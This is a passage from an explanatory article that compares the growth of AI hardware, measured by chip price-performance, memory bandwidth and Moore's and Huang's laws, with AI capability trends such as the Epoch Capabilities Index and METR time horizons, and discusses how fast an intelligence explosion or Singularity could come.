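# The pace of AI progress compared with the pace of hardware, and the debate over how fast a Singularity could come

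## What is being compared, and what is at stake

Artificial intelligence (AI) and the computer chips that run it have both improved exponentially on some measures. People trying to predict how soon machines might transform society have often relied on the trend in chips, which is long and looks easy to extend. Under Moore's law, computing power on a chip has doubled about every two years for five decades. AI has no single record of that kind. Researchers disagree about whether AI advances faster than chips, how much of its progress comes from chips, and whether AI that helps to build better AI could set off a runaway acceleration, which many people call the Singularity. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for several different quantities.

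### Chips, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength or "weight". In training, developers feed the model examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so developers don't write the model's rules by hand. The first stage of training uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The second stage, post-training, uses less computation and refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

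Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images, are good at this, and Nvidia sells most of those used for AI. AMD and Huawei sell rival chips, while Google (with its tensor processing units, or TPUs) and Amazon (with Trainium) have built theirs mainly for their own data centers. Analysts often count all these chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that sold in huge numbers from 2023.

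The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. The largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP. People in the field use "compute" loosely to mean either the amount of calculation or the chips and the electricity that powers them.

Serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all compete for an AI company's chips, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an analysis of proposals to pace AI development. The training run behind a well-known model therefore uses only part of the company's compute. That run has also become a poorer guide to what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models calculate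 for longer before they answer.

### Three inputs, and how to multiply them

AI developers have had better chips, more money to spend on them, and better methods. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of each in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade. Methods have improved by a factor of about 3 a year, measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to match the test score of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by about two-thirds each year.

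Better methods help a laboratory in much the same way as more chips, so researchers often multiply the three factors into one quantity, effective compute. The product here is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year. The factor for methods is much less certain than the one for chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2 to 6 times a year, which would make the product 7.5 to 22.5. The report also counts data as a separate input, which this calculation omits.

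Effective compute is still an input, so we can know that it grew tenfold without knowing how much ability that added. Genewein and colleagues think that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

Some sources state growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T years, its yearly growth factor g is

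g = 2^(1/T)

so a doubling time of 1.7 years means 2^(1/1.7), or about 1.5 times a year. Modest-looking differences in g compound quickly. Five years at 1.5 times a year multiply a quantity by about 7.6, and five years at 5 times a year multiply it by 3,125.

Comparing AI progress with chip progress is awkward because not every measure of AI doubles. The research organization Epoch AI fits a single score to each model from its results on many benchmarks (standardized tests) and calls the scale the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a linear trend with no constant doubling time. Another common measure, the time horizon, does double. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Someone can therefore support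 the claim that AI outpaces chips, or the claim that it doesn't, partly by choosing which measure to use.

### Four things called "hardware progress"

The hardware side has the same problem, because a claim about how much AI hardware improves each year may refer to any of four quantities.

**The speed of one chip**, or chip performance, is the peak number of operations it can do per second in a stated number format. A quoted speed means little without the format, because chips generally process short, less precise numbers faster than long, more precise ones.

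**Speed per dollar**, or price-performance, is chip performance divided by the purchase price, adjusted for inflation. It can grow much more slowly than performance alone. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Across all AI chips sold since 2023, performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs may run much slower. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks a similar series, notes that the purchase price excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

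**The total stock of chips** can grow without any chip getting better, because factories can make more of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, that perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running, and that the world stock tripled during that year.

**Training compute**, the computation used in one training run, has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers increased it by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year and price-performance grew 1.49-fold, which together would increase compute 5.2-fold a year. The two rates cover different periods, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that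 training compute grew far more because of higher spending than because of better chips.

So AI hardware can fairly be described as growing either fivefold a year or by 50% a year. Most people who make confident claims about AI and Moore's law become much less confident when they have to say which rate they mean.

### AGI, transformative AI, intelligence explosion and Singularity

The words for where all this might lead are just as slippery.

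Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ on which people it has to match. Genewein and colleagues use roughly the median human, a much lower standard than the best expert in each field.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out that even electricity did not by itself change civilization that deeply. They also distinguish lesser degrees of transformation.

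An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that arises when AI improves the research that produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes years of advances compressed into months or less. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a version that better software could sustain alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a "full-stack" version that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. A related term, takeoff, refers to the period, which can be slow, in which AI goes from a specified moderate level of capability or impact to a specified extreme one.

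In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is growth that would become infinite in finite time. Suppose that AI capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The intervals add up to two years, so on paper capability grows without limit by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some limit would intervene first. The word usually has a looser meaning, which is any very rapid AI-driven break with past rates of change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were conflating three ideas: technology that accelerates along smooth, predictable curves; a horizon beyond which smarter minds make the future unpredictable; and the intelligence explosion. In their strong forms, these contradict one another. For example,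 a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes both that the future stays predictable and that the smarter machines do not speed up the curve.

Each of the four could come without the others:

- *Transformative AI without AGI.* Karnofsky imagines systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, while lacking many other human abilities.
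- *AGI without transformation.* Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, Chan and colleagues concede, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.
- *AGI without an intelligence explosion.* If new ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a growing workforce of AI researchers would still see progress fade.
- *An intelligence explosion before AGI.* Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated ahead of most other work, so the loop could start with systems that are excellent at AI research and mediocre elsewhere. How long they would stay mediocre is another matter.
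- *An intelligence explosion without a Singularity.* Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still not reach infinity at any date.
- *A Singularity without AI.* In the strict sense this has already turned up in a model of human history. The economist Michael Kremer, as Ord recounts, modeled the last million years of population and technology in 1993 and got a curve of exactly this kind. Real populations have declined to follow it to infinity.

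### Why the pace of chips matters for the rest

That leaves three questions. Is AI advancing faster than chips, and how much of its progress is due to chips? Does progress in AI speed up further progress? And could society change on the scale of the industrial revolution before anyone builds AGI?

If AI progress depends mainly on chips, it will slow when chip improvement slows, and a forecaster can roughly date any upheaval from a semiconductor roadmap. If it depends mainly on spending or methods, the limit is the supply of capital or ideas. By the DeepMind factors, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 7.5 a year (2.5 × 3) if chips stopped improving, 4.5 if investment stayed flat, and 3.75 if there were no new methods. This suggests that chips matter least of the three. But the calculation assumes that the factors are independent, and they probably aren't, because researchers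 find better methods by running experiments, which need chips.

Leading AI companies cannot increase their compute faster than the world's supply forever, however much they spend. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute each year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and, at those growth rates, use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry, whose capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, since chips would keep improving and companies could still do research with their existing compute. But the pace of progress would depend much more on chips and methods than it does now.

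AI that accelerates its own development would need chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Each AI researcher is a running model, so the number of researchers depends on inference compute, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) emphasizes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether software alone could sustain an explosion depends crucially on how far research labor can substitute for compute. If it is a poor substitute, even millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the chip supply would limit the acceleration.

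For the third question, cheaper computing matters even if the best models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if investment stalls but chips and methods keep improving at their recent pace, the compute cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years. Even without AGI, a small business could afford much of what only the richest laboratories can now afford to do with AI.

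## How fast chips improve: measurements from specifications and prices

The claim that a dollar buys about 50% more computing power each year comes from data sheets, price lists and sales estimates. Researchers can use these sources to cover dozens of chips across many years without running a program on any of them. But they have to decide which chips to count, how to weight them and how to treat different number formats, and those decisions can change the answer by a factor of two.

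### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI estimated what buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter the formula is

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP_i × units_i) / Σ (price_i × units_i)

The sums run over 24 chip models. Units_i is the number of chips of model i sold that quarter, and price_i is what a buyer paid for one. TPP_i is the model's Total Processing Performance, its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The result, in constant 2025 dollars, is an average weighted by spending, so chips that sell well count for more.

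Multiplying by bit length corrects for the higher speeds that chips reach with shorter numbers. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second would typically manage 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Comparing the 16-bit speed of an old chip with the 4-bit speed of a new one would therefore show a fourfold improvement even if the chips were identical. All three speeds come to 16,000 trillion when multiplied by bit length.

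The correction isn't perfect. Nvidia's B300 does 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so its score is 56,000 trillion or 36,000 trillion depending on the format. The correction can also be too strict, because a developer who can run a model on 4-bit numbers without losing much accuracy does get the extra speed.

On this measure, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold in under three years. The fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the GB200 and GB300).

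Almost all of the gain in performance per dollar came from the move to Blackwell chips. A dollar spent on an H100 bought only about 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, while a dollar spent on a GB300, a Blackwell chip, bought 2.3 times as much as one spent on an H100. Blackwell's share of spending rose from about 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The move was mostly complete by then, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a gain of only 2% or 3% over the previous quarter. Part of this pattern results from an assumption. Epoch AI holds the price of every chip except the H100 and the very similar H200 constant before adjusting for inflation, so its figures miss any later discounts on the others.

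The record covers only three years and includes one big changeover between chip generations. The confidence interval measures how well a line fits those 12 quarters, and it doesn't predict when the next generation will spread or how good it will be. A longer comparison is more reassuring, because the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 of 2025 also works out at about 49% a year.

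Chip prices also depend on profit margins, not just engineering. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, so the direct cost of its products was about a quarter of its revenue. If competitors forced that margin down, performance per dollar would rise even if chips got no faster.

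### Nvidia's chips since 2007

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied what Nvidia offered for sale, regardless of how many people bought it. The team, based at MIT, collected the specifications of 102 data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and kept the number formats apart. For each specification they fitted an exponential curve,

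Y = α × e^(βt)

where t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β. The yearly growth rate is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit speed β is about 0.484, which gives growth of 62% a year.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
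| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | about 15 years |

Some of the gain in speed came from changes that Nvidia can't easily repeat. It added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and, a year later, Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in a single step. Together these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Nvidia's chips have also grown to nearly the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined several pieces of silicon in one package, which the MIT team counts as one chip. The team doubts that the trends will continue at the same rates, because such short-term solutions may soon bring smaller gains.

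Nvidia also achieved some of the improvement by prioritizing AI over other uses. Scientific simulations often need precise 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit speed of its top chips has fallen since 2022.

Chip speed at 16-bit precision grew 62% a year, but speed per dollar of launch price grew only 41%. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real rate is somewhat higher and fairly close to Epoch AI's 49%. The MIT figure is weakened by missing prices for roughly a third of the chips. Still, the agreement is encouraging because the methods differ: one estimate covers three years and weights chips by sales, while the other covers 18 years and ignores sales.

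### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, describes a doubling every two years in the number of transistors on a chip. It does not describe the chip's speed or price. For decades the distinction hardly mattered because smaller transistors used less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it.

If speed doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would grow 41% a year. Nvidia's AI chips have clearly improved faster than that, but they have also become more expensive and use more power. The rated power of Nvidia's best data-center chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. On the MIT figures, 16-bit speed per dollar has grown 41% a year, the same rate as Moore's law.

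"Huang's law" describes much faster improvement. It is named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until 2026. In his original wording, GPUs improved 25-fold every five years, or doubled about every 1.1 years. By 2024 the claim had become a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That is 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The fastest rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found in any single format was 73% a year, a little over half that.

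They blame the mixing of number formats. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of 4. The B200 figure also assumes "sparsity", a trick that lets the chip skip zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Sparsity doubles the nominal speed, but many programs can't use it. By a rough calculation, removing these two factors shrinks the thousandfold gain to about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Much of the remaining excess probably comes from the starting point, since the P100 was the last major chip before Tensor Cores.

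Huang's law describes past gains better than it predicts future ones, because part of those gains came from using numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave only one bit.

### How the method changes the answer

Older estimates are no longer a good guide to today's pace, but they show how much the measured rate depends on the choice of chips. Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing had been falling tenfold about every 4 years, but that a tenfold drop now seemed to take about 12. She warned that errors in the data were large enough to hide several years of progress. Epoch AI later compiled data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and got three different rates from that one dataset.

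| Estimate | What it counts | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Slower recent trend, to 2017 | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | Best value on sale each month | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | All 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | GPUs used in AI research | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 31% |
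| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 1.7 years | 49% |

The lower rows of the table mostly cover chips designed for AI, in the formats that AI uses, so the table is not evidence that chips are improving ever faster. Epoch AI suspected that even its 40% figure for chips used in research partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and considered the rate for all GPUs more reliable. The 2023–2025 series deliberately includes that kind of shift because it is meant to measure what buyers got.

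Some apparent disagreements between estimates disappear when speed is measured per dollar. The MIT team found that 32-bit speed grew 51% a year, against 28% in a 2024 Epoch AI dataset that covers a much wider range of devices. Per dollar, the rates are 31% and 30%.

### Memory and real-world speed

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Its quoted speed is a fair guide to its actual speed when a program uses each number many times before fetching the next. If the program uses each number only once or twice, the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the chip, limits the program's speed. Engineers call this limit the memory wall.

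Memory bandwidth is falling further behind computing speed. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed per unit of bandwidth has grown 32.5% a year. After ten years at that rate, a program has to do about 17 times as many operations on each piece of data to keep the chip busy. Bandwidth per dollar has grown only 7.8% a year, doubling in about nine years. For a task limited entirely by bandwidth, 7.8% is closer to the true rate of hardware progress than 41% or 49%. Using shorter numbers reduces the problem, because the same bandwidth carries more of them, but developers can't shorten them indefinitely.

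Quoted speeds are optimistic for reasons besides memory. Nvidia bases them on a "boost" clock rate, which a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Real speed also depends on software and on the network that joins thousands of chips. The published growth rates would still be right if programs always reached the same fraction of peak speed, but neither Epoch AI nor the MIT team measured that fraction. The rates are too high if it is falling as memory lags, and too low if better software is raising it.

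The gap between specifications and use is especially awkward for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. NVIDIA (2026) claims ten times the "agent throughput" of the previous generation, the rate at which a large installation runs AI programs that work through many steps. The figure comes from the seller and covers a system of five kinds of rack, including separate processors, storage and networking. The memory on each chip has hardly grown. The MIT team's data list 270 gigabytes for the B300, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* gives 288 for a Rubin GPU.

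Rubin's price is also hard to compare with Epoch AI's prices, which cover only the chip and its card or module. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives estimates of $5 million to $7.8 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about $69,000 to $108,000 per GPU, but these include the rest of the rack. Dividing Nvidia's tenfold claim by a rack price would therefore give a number that isn't comparable with either series.

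### Rents and shortages

Many AI companies rent chips, and in 2026 rising rents worked against the trend toward more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. But customers renewing multiyear rentals of chips from the H100's generation have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). A customer who pays double for the same chip gets half as much computing per dollar. Rents for the newer B300 have risen more than 60% since its introduction. Both rental figures come from Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, who has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, and "up to twice" is the largest increase rather than the average.

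Memory is one cause of the shortage. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks and each rack uses 576, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Nvidia said in December that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which would need about 576,000 stacks. StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of an Nvidia earnings call, reports that memory prices had already risen more than expected by August. It also lists power, land and production capacity as limits on supply. Nvidia has signed agreements to expand production of substrates, the layered boards on which chips sit.

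So far Nvidia has absorbed some of the extra cost. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter after October, as Rubin shipments grow. It may not keep absorbing the cost. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year.

Demand for chips is still growing. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, much faster than performance per dollar, so buyers must be spending more. NVIDIA (2026) told investors in August that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. If memory factories can't expand as quickly as spending, part of that money will raise prices instead of buying more chips. Performance per dollar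 could then stall for a while even if engineers keep making faster chips.

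## How fast AI improves: measurements from tests and prices

Chip speed has an agreed unit, the FLOP per second, though number formats complicate it, but AI ability has none. Researchers have instead scored models on tests, measured the length of the tasks they can do, and tracked the price of a given result. Each method produces a yearly rate, but only some of these rates can sensibly be compared with the 49% for chips.

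### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor long-run measure of AI progress because it covers a narrow range of difficulty. Models score near zero for a while, improve quickly, and then get almost everything right. The benchmark is then "saturated" and can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's far stronger o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older and easier test.

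Ho and colleagues got around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their equation, which also underlies the ECI, is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which is high when the questions are about equally hard, so that models go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them.

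If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model four units above it scores 98%. The first two units add 38 percentage points to the score, and the next two add only 10. A small gain in score on a nearly saturated test can therefore mean a large gain in ability.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the published scores. Models don't all need a score on every test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairings, but the tests had enough models in common to link them all. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise it shows over time comes from the scores themselves.

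The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every C and D leaves the difference between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every α gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and Epoch AI rescales the results for the ECI. A model with an ECI of 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one with 80, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

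Differences between scores are meaningful. The current rate of 14 points a year dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, so it is fair to conclude that reasoning models brought progress more than twice as fast on this scale. But nobody can say whether 14 points a year is faster or slower than the rate at which chips improve.

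A single overall score also hides differences between a model's skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top overall score, 166, with 170 in math and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. If those scales are comparable, Astra's math is about five months of average progress ahead of its software engineering.

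AI companies keep their own versions of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* However, one company's rate is an unreliable guide to the whole field. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with its rivals.

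### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which measures tasks in a familiar unit, the time a person needs to complete them.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. AI models then try each task several times, and METR fits this curve to each model's results:

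probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The slope, β, describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 0.6, it is only about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

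| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

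METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Even the slowest of these rates is far above the rate of improvement in chips.

The measured rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. In the same update, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. The models themselves had not changed, but GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These shifts were the main reason the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

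### Why long horizons are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so its interval runs from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein has warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy", Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

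METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that, with so few hard tasks, even a model's results on easy ones can move its time horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails one. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its measured horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

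Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers the same model's horizon to about 7 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting method that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%. The 89-day doubling time was calculated before this correction, but a 20% cut is only about a third of one doubling, so it affects the trend much less than it affects a single model's horizon.

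The trend is in general more reliable than the individual results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, it overestimates every model's horizon by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the error varies with task length. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

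METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In that update, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have time horizons of about one human work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. That is about tenfold growth a year, slower than the 17-fold growth METR measured in January but still much faster than the trend since 2019.

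### Test tasks and real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges many differences between its tasks and ordinary jobs. Its tasks have clear goals, involve no colleagues or competitors, and rarely penalize mistakes. The people it times are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project.

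Testing a narrow range of tasks is a less serious problem for measuring the trend in time horizons than for measuring their level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

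Judgment is harder to test in this way. The November update included some tasks with no checkable answer, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of math problems with known answers, but they have no equivalent supply of research directions marked right or wrong.

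AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from company data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

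Part of that gap comes from the definition of a task's length. An expert may do a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that explained a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap would remain, which is still large.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the benchmarks predict. The success rates above suggest how that can be true while the agents are clearly getting better. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each range of task lengths reduced to its midpoint on a log scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two data points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have started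 giving agents different tasks. Still, agents that now do many long tasks but fail unpredictably on short ones would produce this pattern, and how fast they seemed to improve would depend on how reliable a user needed them to be.

### One gain, linear or exponential

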